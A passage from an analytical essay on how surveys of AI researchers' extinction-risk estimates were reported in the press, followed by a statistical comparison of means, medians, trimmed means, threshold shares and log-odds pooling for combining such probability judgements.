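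The figure is the share of respondents above a threshold, and it could have come from any of three questions in the survey. On the question with five outcomes, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance. On the basic direct question, the median was 5 percent, so fewer than half answered 10 percent or more. Only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 people who answered it, out of 738 respondents, gave 10 percent or more. If the figure came from this question, "half" means a little over 80 people, while readers of the essay would have assumed more than 350.

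The 162 people had estimated the risk from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", but the essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin attributed it to future AI systems in general. The essay still mentioned disempowerment, which some who repeated the claim left out. By the time Sundin attacked it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the claim was that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk of AI killing us. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) was more precise, with "nearly half" and the fuller wording of the outcome. Even people trying to correct the claim made mistakes. After several edits, a post in one online discussion attached the 48 percent to the loss-of-control wording, which belongs to a different question.

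The aeroplane analogy distorts the answers in another way. On the loss-of-control question in 2022, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 20.5 percent, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 31 percent. To match the survey, the worried half of the engineers would have to put the chance of a crash at roughly one in three or higher, on average, and the other half, whom the essay leaves out, would put it at 10 percent or less.

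Sundin wrote that what Harari, Harris, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had claimed "isn't true", and sent readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. That is too harsh on the number itself. With 162 respondents, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 points, but when AI Impacts asked 661 people the same question in 2023, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. The claim's wording is weaker. In its FAQ, AI Impacts responds to the complaint about small subsamples by noting that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four versions had medians of 5 percent or, in one case, 10 percent. This is a good defence of the claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance, but the claim that half of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance still holds for only one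 of the four versions.

### The reports of January 2024

The headline number changed when AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 round on 4 January 2024. Scientific American later described the early headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Its own article was one of the few to explain that the figure meant half of the respondents had given a probability of 5 percent or more.

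Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is the plainest example. On the survey question with five outcomes, about 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent and about 38 percent gave at least 10, so only about a fifth gave an answer of at least 5 but less than 10 percent. The article doesn't mention that 5 percent is a median, which gives the impression that researchers broadly agreed on it.

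The article's first sentence also misapplies the 5 percent figure to AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. Loss of control was the only version of the question with a median of 10 percent. Further down, Gizmodo reports that roughly half of the optimists, meaning those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, gave a "non-zero" possibility of extinction. In the survey, 48 percent of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Anyone who answered 1 percent also gave a non-zero possibility, so the share for "non-zero" must be at least 48 percent and is probably a good deal higher.

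The headline of Felton (2024), *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, is accurate. The line beneath it adds that "overall" the researchers put the odds at around five percent. That figure is the median answer, but "overall" makes it sound like an estimate the researchers agreed on as a group.

The technology newsletter IT Brew went further and called 5 percent an "average estimate". Most readers would take that to be the mean, which was 16.2 percent on the basic question. The article opens with a joking "Phew" because experts had "only" said 5 percent, an opening that would have been harder to write if the figure had been about one in six.

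Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, reported that only about 5 percent of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. The 5 percent was the median probability that respondents gave, but Decrypt presented it as a share of researchers, implying that the other 95 percent were unconcerned. The claim is accidentally correct if "a high chance" means 70 percent or more, since Kauk puts the 95th percentile of the 2023 answers at 70 percent, which means about one researcher in twenty answered that high. But 47 percent of researchers gave a probability of 10 percent or more, so by that threshold Decrypt's figure was too low by a factor of about nine.

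Some outlets reported the share of respondents whose answers reached a given probability. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) took its figures from New Scientist and reported that almost 58 percent of respondents "said there's a 5% chance" of extinction and other outcomes. In the survey, 58 percent is the share who gave 5 percent *or more*. FOX 9's headline does say "at least", but it applies the phrase to the risk itself, as though scientists had established a minimum. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported the result more accurately, saying that a majority of respondents thought AI smarter than humans would entail a 5 percent or greater chance. It also kept the condition that such AI exists, which respondents had to assume for this question and which most other reports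 dropped.

The best explanation for general readers came from Kelsey Piper's newsletter at Vox. Piper reported the 5 percent median for 2022, said that it "obscures some fierce disagreement", and added that 48 percent of respondents gave answers of 10 percent or more and 25 percent answered zero. Those three figures let a reader sketch the distribution, except for its upper tail. Piper made one error, writing that most respondents consider both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes "probable". Most consider an extremely bad outcome possible, but in the 2023 survey only about one in ten gave it a probability of 25 percent or more.

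### The mean of 14.4 percent

The preprint included the means from the start, but they reached readers mainly through later reference texts. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has given a mean of 14.4 percent alongside the median of 5 percent. That mean comes from the version of the question with a 100-year deadline and is the lowest of the three means for the direct questions. A writer who leaves out the median and the deadline might report only that "AI researchers put the risk at 14.4 percent". Someone who remembered the 5 percent figure from the headlines of January 2024 could then conclude that researchers had become almost three times as worried, although both numbers come from the same survey.

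Academic writers sometimes cite only the medians. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between AI companies, cites the AI Impacts survey only for "medians of 5 to 10 percent". Its baseline is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, a figure it takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it also runs a cautious case at 25 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the model can no longer reproduce the amount of racing it is built to match. All three of the survey's medians for the direct questions (5, 5 and 10 percent) fall below that threshold, and all three means (14.4, 16.2 and 19.4 percent) are above it. This doesn't affect the paper's results, because the survey isn't an input to the model and its questions don't assume full-speed development. But an economist who did use the survey's figures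 as an input could match the amount of racing with any of the means and with none of the medians.

### Three percent of researchers

A much lower number appeared in 2025. A team at University College London had asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the written answers by topic. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent (about 126) concerned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent).

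O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published the full paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in March 2026. They describe a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" and wanted to find out whether researchers in general share the priorities of those voices. Their survey had more than 4,000 respondents, and they believe it is the largest of its kind yet.

The 3 percent from UCL is a share of researchers, while the 5 percent from AI Impacts is a median probability of extinction. The figures are close and both seem to measure how seriously researchers take extinction, but very little about one can be inferred from the other. The UCL share would be zero if every researcher put the risk at 5 percent but worried most about misinformation, and it would be 100 percent if they all put the risk at only 1 percent but worried about extinction most.

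The first of these cases is plausible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than 80 percent of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading misinformation, and the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent. People can worry most about a harm they consider nearly certain and still see a one in twenty chance of a much worse one. Respondents to the UCL question could name a main worry but didn't have to estimate how likely any harm was.

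The UCL team's categories also lower the figure for existential risk. AI Impacts asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, while the UCL team counted existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0) and disempowerment (1.0) separately. The three add up to at most 8.4 percent, and somewhat less if any answers fell into two categories. A total of about 8 percent would be close to misinformation, which ranked third, while existential risk alone ranks sixteenth. The general finding holds either way, because even the combined total is a small minority of the answers.

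Karanam acknowledges some of this, writing that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The post still presents the result as a correction to "media hype" about extinction. The result is good evidence against the idea that researchers mostly think about extinction, but the team didn't collect probability estimates, so it can't be used to correct one.

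### September 2026: one researcher's number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic over the dangers of AI, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate made the headlines. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) both gave the number and the outcome in their titles but left out the decade, although the BBC report that Slashdot quotes includes it.

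The ten-year deadline makes Hubinger's figure unusual. In the 2023 survey, 41 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance within 100 years, so his figure would look fairly ordinary without the deadline. With it, the figure is far above what most experts have said. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the LEAP panel in June 2026 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave more than twice that probability to AI killing everyone in less than half the time.

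Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, without a figure. At the end of the month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* carried a Reuters story on video testimonies collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The article's subheadline was about Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) listed estimates in the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and noted what each one assumed. The last two rows of the table come from that list.

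| Researcher | Probability of human extinction | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | ten years | none stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | none stated | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | none stated | none stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

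These four people chose to speak up, so they aren't a representative sample, and it doesn't make sense to average their answers. Two of the figures are also only lower limits. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

Axios combined individuals' estimates with a survey. Its *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside those of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the companion article, Scribner listed Musk at around 20 percent, Amodei at 10 to 25, Hinton at 10 to 20 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99. Yann LeCun, the sceptic on the list, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. With each range taken at its midpoint and LeCun counted as zero, the five estimates have a median of 17.5 percent and a mean of about 30, and Yampolskiy's accounts for 20 points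 of that mean. Four of the five are at 10 percent or above, compared with 47 percent of the researchers who answered the basic question in 2023. The list, which was meant to show how scattered opinions are, therefore also makes experts look more worried than the surveys do.

A bar chart above this list showed "experts' estimated likelihood" of catastrophic harm by 2030, with dangerous AI capabilities at the top at 21.5 percent. The chart's label omits that the bars are means from the Delphi study and that a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. Nearly everybody alive would survive a disaster of that size, but a reader of an article headed "Here's how AI could kill us all" will see 21.5 percent from a panel and 20 percent from Musk and take the one as confirming the other.

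Scribner included the best warning in any of the September reports, Hinton's remark that anyone giving such probabilities was "really just making a wild guess". The article's opening is less careful. It describes researchers shaking the world by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, but three quarters of the respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had already given a non-zero chance of an extremely bad outcome, though without a deadline. The September statements differed in who made them, how high the probabilities were, and how soon the outcome might come.

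By November the headline statistic was again a headcount, this time about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, an article for Digital Journal, led with the finding that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's summary doesn't identify the survey, so the figure can't be matched to a questionnaire. Still, a majority is safer to report than most of the numbers above. If the options run from "faster" to "stop", the median respondent also wants at least a slowdown, and a few extreme answers could not have produced that result. The figure doesn't separate those who want to slow down from those who want to stop.

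### Why writers chose different numbers

The first number is the easiest for a busy reporter to lift, and the 5 percent in the January 2024 headline may well have come from the social media thread in which AI Impacts announced the survey. DailyAI reproduced part of the thread, whose third point began "Median 5% or more" and then gave the shares above 10 percent. Removing "Median" and "or more" leaves the figure in the headline. The preprint's abstract gave no median for extinction, only the shares of respondents who put the risk at 10 percent or more. This is decent circumstantial evidence that the thread was the source, though it doesn't show that any given reporter read it. The order of the numbers had little influence in 2022, when AI Impacts put the 5 percent median ahead of the 48 percent in its summary but the claim that spread was "half".

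There is firmer evidence that journalists use the figures their sources give them. FOX 9 credited New Scientist and repeated its 58 percent figure. Axios credited its chart to the Delphi team and linked to an account by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. The paper's table has means and no medians, so a journalist could hardly have printed medians without reanalysing the data. Press offices can also steer attention away from probabilities. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release about the same study, opened with the sectors under severe threat, such as finance and national security.

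Writers probably also prefer a single number because it is easier to explain. "A 5 percent chance" needs no explanation, but "Fifty-eight percent gave at least a 5 percent chance" combines a share of respondents with a probability. FOX 9, Gizmodo (when describing the optimists) and apparently Decrypt got sentences of this kind wrong. Their errors show that the statistic is hard to write about, but not that other writers avoided it for that reason.

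In January 2024, the reports described here led with a number about a quarter as large as the highest figure available, a mean of 19.4 percent for loss of control that appeared in a table of the preprint. Newsworthiness alone doesn't explain that choice, though perhaps nobody looked at the table. It better explains the coverage in September 2026, when the most reported number came from an insider at a leading AI company who was backing a colleague's public warning. That is a stronger story than a survey of anonymous researchers, especially an old one. Axios remarked that the world behind such estimates had changed dramatically within a year, which is also a reasonable ground for not going back to figures from 2023. But that doesn't explain why the medians from June 2026 were reported so little.

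There is some evidence that writers choose the number that suits their stance. Harari, Harris and Raskin wanted to alarm their readers and cited the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance; Karanam wanted to calm an overheated debate and cited the 3 percent figure. Yet people who are worried about AI often cite the low number too. Katja Grace told IT Brew that 5 percent was "totally bad news". Soares and Yudkowsky, whose own estimates are very high, make the same argument in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They write that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet should be cause for "extreme alarm". A campaigner who thinks like this does not need the mean, and may prefer the median because it is harder to dismiss as the work of a few extremists.

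## What each statistic does with extreme answers

In *One Vote, One Value* (1907), a letter to the journal *Nature*, the English statistician Francis Galton asked how a jury should agree on damages when every juror has a different figure in mind. He rejected the mean because it "would give a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

Galton recommended the median, which he called the middlemost estimate. He argued that a majority of the jury would find any other sum either too high or too low. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the basic question was 16.2 percent. About 53 percent of the researchers answered below 10 percent, so most of them would find that mean too high.

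### An ox with two averages

A week later, in *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton tried the median on 787 entries from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Competitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median guess was 1,207 lb, less than 1 percent above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

R. H. Hooker, another statistician, wrote to *Nature* to ask about the mean. He agreed that the median is useful when a small group contains one or two cranks. But buyers and sellers depend for their living on skill in judging cattle, and Hooker doubted that the median of skilled guesses would be closer to the truth than the mean. He estimated a mean of 1,196 lb from the percentiles Galton had published. Galton replied to Hooker (1907) with the exact mean, 1,197 lb, which was 1 lb from the true weight.

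Galton kept to his view anyway. He declined to debate the general merits of the two averages, but pointed out that leaving out one value moves the median by only half a place in the ranking, while in a small group it can change the mean a great deal. Many people now know the ox story as one about the mean. *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, includes a complaint that they know it from James Surowiecki's retelling, and that Galton reported the mean only in reply to a question and never defended it.

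The guesses of the ox's weight are a poor guide to surveys of AI risk because their mean and median were less than 1 percent apart. Their 95th percentile was only 7 percent above the median, while in the 2023 AI Impacts survey it was 14 times the median. Hooker could also check both averages against the ox's true weight, but nobody can do this for p(doom).

### What the mean and the median minimise

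Researchers who study how to combine forecasts call a weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), defines the linear pool of n answers p₁, …, pₙ as w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1. The mean is the linear pool in which each answer has weight 1/n.

The median is the single number with the smallest total distance from the answers, and the mean is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances. In the invented sample of ten answers (0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent), the distances add up to 166.9 points from the median of 5 and 210.1 points from the mean of 18.3. The squared distances add up to 9,574 from the median and 7,802 from the mean.

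As a marker moves up the scale from 0, each point brings it one point closer to everyone above it and one point further from everyone below it. The total distance therefore falls until there are as many people below the marker as above it, regardless of how far away they are. With squared distances, the effect of a small move is proportional to the distance, so someone 70 points away counts 35 times as much as someone 2 points away. The expert who said 90 percent accounts for two thirds of the sum of the squared distances from the mean.

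The economist J. M. Keynes warned that measurements alone can't tell us which average is the most probable true value. We also have to assume how likely errors of each size are. If errors follow the normal curve, the mean is the best choice. If the probability of an error falls by a constant factor with each extra point, very large errors are more common than under the normal curve, and the median is the best choice. Neither curve suits p(doom) well, because both are symmetrical, while estimates of a small risk have far more room to be too high than too low.

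### How many bad answers it takes

In a group of n people, one changed answer can move the mean by at most 100/n points, when someone switches from 0 to 100. The limit is 10 points in a group of ten, but less than 0.08 points among the 1,321 researchers who answered the basic question. In a linear pool with unequal weights, the limit is 100 times the person's weight.

Changing one answer moves the median by at most one place in the ranking. This usually makes little or no difference to its value, but it can make a large one. If five people answer 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the median is 0. If one of the first three changes their answer to 100, the median jumps to 100, while the mean rises only from 40 to 60. The median is stable when many answers are close to the middle, but a group split into two camps may have none there.

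Statisticians measure a statistic's resistance to bad data by its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad answers that can push it arbitrarily far off. For the median, that share is one half. For the mean, a single bad answer is enough if the scale is open-ended, as AI Impacts found when it entered "never" as 100 million years. On a scale that stops at 100, the error in the mean is limited and grows in proportion to the number of bad answers.

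Suppose that pranksters had joined the 1,321 researchers in 2023 and had all answered 100 percent:

| Pranksters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 22% | 10% |
| 660 | 44% | about 20% |
| 1,322 | 58% | 100% |

The first hundred pranksters would double the median, because the middle of the ranking was already close to the point where answers jump from 5 to 10. They would raise the mean by only about a third. With 660 pranksters, the median would be less than half the mean. Once the pranksters outnumbered the researchers, the median would be the pranksters' answer.

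### Trimming and counting

A *trimmed mean* leaves out the k lowest and the k highest answers and averages the n − 2k that remain. It minimises the sum of squared distances to those answers. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a "trimmed opinion pool" from 2014 that drops some forecasts before averaging the others.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers from the invented sample gives a mean of 11.6 percent. Dropping two answers from each end gives 7.2 percent, and dropping three gives 5.5 percent. Dropping four leaves only the two fives in the middle, so the result is the median. The analyst has to decide how much to trim, and in this sample the result ranges from 5 to 18.3 percent depending on that choice.

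The breakdown point of a trimmed mean is just above k/n, the share trimmed from each end. But even a single bad answer can shift the trimmed mean considerably by pushing another extreme answer back into the average. If the expert who said 0 had said 100 instead, trimming one answer from each end would remove the 100 and keep the 90. The trimmed mean would rise from 11.6 to 22.9 percent, slightly more than the ordinary mean's rise from 18.3 to 28.3 percent.

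The share above a threshold t is the percentage of answers that are at least t. It equals the mean after replacing every answer that reaches t with 100 and every other answer with 0, so it minimises the sum of squared distances to these new values. One person can move it by at most 100/n points, where n is the number of answers. Bad answers affect it in proportion to their number, as they do the mean.

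An expert changes this share only by moving an answer across the threshold. If the share counts answers of at least 10 percent, a change from 9.9 to 10 percent affects it as much as a change from 0 to 100. The share also depends on whether answers of exactly 10 percent count. In the invented sample, 40 percent of the experts gave a probability of at least 10 percent, but only 30 percent gave a probability above 10 percent.

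### Averaging odds

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To get the geometric mean of odds, multiply everyone's odds together, take the n-th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is O / (1 + O).

Neyman calls the geometric mean of the odds the *logarithmic pool*, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. The pool minimises the sum of squared distances to the answers on the log-odds scale.

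Taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give combined probabilities of extinction and survival that don't add up to 100 percent. If two people put the risk of extinction at 10 and 90 percent, the geometric mean is 30 percent. Their probabilities of survival are 90 and 10 percent, which also have a geometric mean of 30 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. The odds of extinction are 1/9 and 9, and their geometric mean is 1, which gives a probability of 50 percent for each outcome.

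When answers are moderate, the geometric mean of odds gives nearly the same result as the mean of probabilities. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine 30 and 80 percent and get 57 percent from the geometric mean of odds and 55 percent from the mean. The results can differ widely when an answer is close to 0 or 100 percent. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric mean of odds combines 0.1 and 50 percent to about 3 percent, whereas the mean is about 25 percent. If the lower answer were one in a million, the geometric mean of odds would give 0.1 percent, and the mean would still be about 25 percent.

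Raising an answer from 50 to 90 percent multiplies its odds by nine, and lowering one from 5 to 0.6 percent divides its odds by about nine, so the two changes are about the same size on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, the first change is about nine times as large, so it moves the mean about nine times as far.

### What to do with a zero

A single answer of 0 makes the geometric mean of odds zero, as it does with an ordinary geometric mean. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". Similarly, a single answer of 100 percent forces the combined estimate to 100 percent. If a group contains both, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Tammet and colleagues warn that software that returns 50 percent in this case is applying a convention that isn't part of the rule.

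The invented sample contains one zero, and the result depends on what an analyst does with it:

| Treatment of the answer 0 | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as 0 | 0% | 18.3% |
| Replaced with one in a billion | 1.3% | 18.3% |
| Replaced with one in a million | 2.5% | 18.3% |
| Replaced with 0.01% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| Left out | 7.5% | 20.3% |

Replacing the zeros with one in a billion instead of one in a million halves the combined odds, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. In general, if a fraction z of the respondents answered 0, making the replacement a thousand times smaller divides the combined odds by about 1,000^z. For the AI question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 7 of 163 answers were zero, the factor is 1.3. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at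 exactly 0, so an analyst who chose one in a billion over one in a million would divide the combined odds by 5.6.

The next table shows how each statistic changes when one of the ten experts changes an answer. For the geometric mean of odds, an answer of 0 counts as one in a million.

| Statistic | Original answers | 90% becomes 99.99% | 0.1% becomes one in a million | 0 becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
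| Mean | 18.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% | 28.3% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 22.9% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Share at 10% or more | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 20.7% |

In a mostly unworried group like this one, the mean is sensitive mainly to experts who are almost certain of extinction. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. It doubles when the most worried expert becomes almost certain and halves when a sceptic becomes more sceptical.

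### Exaggerating on purpose

A respondent might exaggerate to bring the published figure closer to their own view. In the invented sample, the expert who believes the risk is 20 percent could make the mean exactly 20 by answering 36.9. The expert who believes it is 50 percent could raise the mean to 23.3 by answering 100. Experts with low estimates have less room to exaggerate, since they can't answer below 0. The expert who believes the risk is 10 percent could lower the mean by only one point by answering 0.

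If all ten kept adjusting their answers until nobody could gain by another change, eight would say 0 and two would say 100. The mean would be 20 percent, close to the honest mean of 18.3 percent, although only one of the ten answers would be sincere.

An expert whose estimate is 20 percent can't pull a median of 5 percent toward 20 by giving a false answer. Answering 99 wouldn't change the median, because 20 is already above it. Answering below 5 could lower the median, which would move it further from 20.

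The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general theorem about this in 1980. Weymark (2011) restates it in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. The theorem assumes that the possible results lie on a line and that each person has one favourite point. On each side of that point, people like a result less the further away it is. The theorem also assumes that the rule for choosing a result uses only the favourite points, so the rule can't account for how strongly people feel.

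Moulin also identified all the rules that are safe from strategic answers, treat everyone alike and never choose a result when everyone prefers another. Each rule takes the median of the n respondents' favourite points and n − 1 fixed values. By placing the fixed values at the ends of the scale, a survey designer can select the answer at any chosen rank, including the 75th percentile. That percentile is as safe from exaggeration as the median, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the median.

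It also doesn't cover the usual practice of averaging the two middle answers when the total number of answers is even. Galton advised juries of twelve to do this with the sixth and seventh figures. If those are £100 and £120, the award is £110. The juror who wants £120 can get it by writing £140, as long as the eighth figure is at least £140. Weymark notes that the economist Duncan Black, who studied the median as the outcome of majority voting, dealt with even-numbered groups by letting one person break ties. In a large survey the problem is negligible, because the two middle answers are usually the same round number.

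The assumption about motives is a more serious limitation. A researcher who puts the risk at 2 percent may want the published figure to be as high as possible so that governments pay attention. Answering 50 could raise the median by moving this person from below it to above it. A smaller exaggeration is enough to raise the share of answers at or above 10 percent, since someone who believes 9 only has to write 10. And anyone willing to write 0 can bring the geometric mean of odds down to zero, unless the analyst adjusts or excludes that answer.

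Respondents to a large anonymous survey are probably not very tempted to give an extreme answer just to move the mean. Among 1,321 respondents, one person can move it by less than 0.1 percentage points. One person could have moved it by up to 1.7 points among the 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, and by up to 4.8 points among the 21 people in the ICLR poll that was meant to settle a bet.

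### Averaging and multiplying medians

The creator of that bet sensibly decided against averaging medians, because the result depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the ten experts in the invented sample are split into one group with the answers 0, 0.1, 20, 50 and 90 and another with 1, 2, 5, 5 and 10. The group medians are 20 and 5 percent, which average 12.5. If the groups are instead 0, 0.1, 1, 50 and 90 and 2, 5, 5, 10 and 20, the medians are 1 and 5 percent, which average 3. The median of all ten answers is 5 percent in both cases.

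Averaging the group means, weighted by group size, always gives the mean of the whole sample, which is 18.3 percent here. An analyst needs the individual answers to find the overall median, and can tell from the group medians only that it is somewhere between the lowest and the highest of them.

Multiplying medians can produce much larger errors. Suppose experts estimate the probability of each of three steps towards a catastrophe: someone builds very powerful AI, it has harmful goals, and nobody stops it. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. At every step, 60 percent of the experts answer 90 percent and the others answer 1 percent, and each expert's answer at one step is unrelated to their answers at the others.

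The median is 90 percent at each step, and multiplying the three medians gives 73 percent. But only about 22 percent of the experts answer 90 percent all three times. Another 43 percent answer 90 percent twice and 1 percent once, which puts their estimate for the whole chain at 0.8 percent. The remaining experts have lower estimates. The median expert therefore puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.8 percent, about one ninetieth of the 73 percent. The mean is 54.4 percent at each step, and multiplying the three means gives 16.1 percent, which is also the mean of the experts' own estimates for the whole chain.

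Multiplying the means works here only because the answers at different steps are unrelated. If the same 60 percent of experts answered 90 percent at every step, their estimates for the whole chain would be 73 percent and everyone else's would be one in a million. The median for the whole chain would then be 73 percent, which is also the product of the medians. The mean would be 44 percent, but the product of the means would still be 16.1 percent. Multiplying each expert's three answers before taking a mean or a median gives the right figure in both cases.

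## How much weight extreme answers deserve

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 90 percent may have studied the subject for years or may have answered in a few seconds. How much weight such answers deserve depends on which is more common and on how the combined estimate will be used.

### Careless and insincere answers

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a survey and 40 of them write 100 percent without meaning it. If the 960 sincere answers have a mean of *m* percent, the overall mean is 0.96*m* + 4. The 40 answers raise the mean by 4 points if *m* is 0 and by 3.2 points if *m* is 20. The overall median is halfway between the 500th and 501st answers from the bottom, which are at about the 52nd percentile of the sincere answers, so the 40 answers raise the median by only about two percentiles.

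A shift of two percentiles usually doesn't change the median, but it can when a group is almost evenly split. On the loss-of-control question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 51.4 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so the median was 10 percent. If 4 percent of all the answers were insincere 100s, only 49.4 percent of the sincere answers would be 10 percent or more, and their median would be below 10 percent, probably 5. The mean would fall proportionally much less, from 19.4 to 16 percent.

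It is hard to know how many answers were insincere, but insincere claims of near-certainty can't explain most of the gap between mean and median. On the basic question, at most 5 percent of respondents gave an answer above 70. Even if all of them had written 100 as a joke, the mean of the remaining answers would be 11.8 percent, still more than twice the median.

Some people may also write 50 because they have no idea. If 8 percent of the respondents to the basic question did this, they would account for 4 points of its 16.2 percent mean. Without them, the mean would be 13.3 percent and the median would still be 5. The gap between the two AI Impacts question formats supports this explanation in the 2023 survey, but much less in the 2022 survey.

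AI forecasting systems have a similar problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that makes several attempts at each forecast and enters 50 percent when an attempt fails. If nine attempts gave 2 percent and the tenth failed, the mean would be 6.8 percent, while averaging the log odds would give 2.9 percent. A programmer can find and delete the failed attempt, but a survey analyst can't tell a 50 that means "I don't know" from one that means "as likely as not". Deleting every 50 would remove answers from people like Geoffrey Irving, who has publicly put the risk at about 50 percent.

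Heaping on round numbers is a weaker reason to distrust high answers than careless answering is. People who round 43 or 56 to 50 are off by a few points, and errors in the two directions largely cancel out in the mean. Random answers between 0 and 100 average 50, so careless replies tend to raise the mean of any group whose sincere answers average less than that.

### Answers that reflect different information

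*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) contrasts two explanations for disagreement among forecasters. One is measurement error, where each forecaster gives the true probability with some random error, which averaging reduces. The other is that forecasters know different things. Averaging then works badly, because the average tends to be too close to 50 percent even when each forecaster is well calibrated, and it can never fall outside the range of the individual answers.

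Suppose two researchers with independent evidence both answer 10 percent. If both started from 1 percent, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of extinction by 11, and someone who had all the evidence would put the risk at 55 percent. If both started from 50 percent, each has found evidence that divides the odds by 9, and the combined figure would be 1.2 percent. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 10 percent in both cases. (Researchers who read the same papers have much less independent evidence than this, so the effect would be smaller.)

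No formula that uses only the estimates can treat every outlier correctly, because the numbers alone don't show whether the outlier knows more than the others. In the comments on Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader replies with the same ten numbers, but as estimates of the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth says one in ten after looking up the sequence and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

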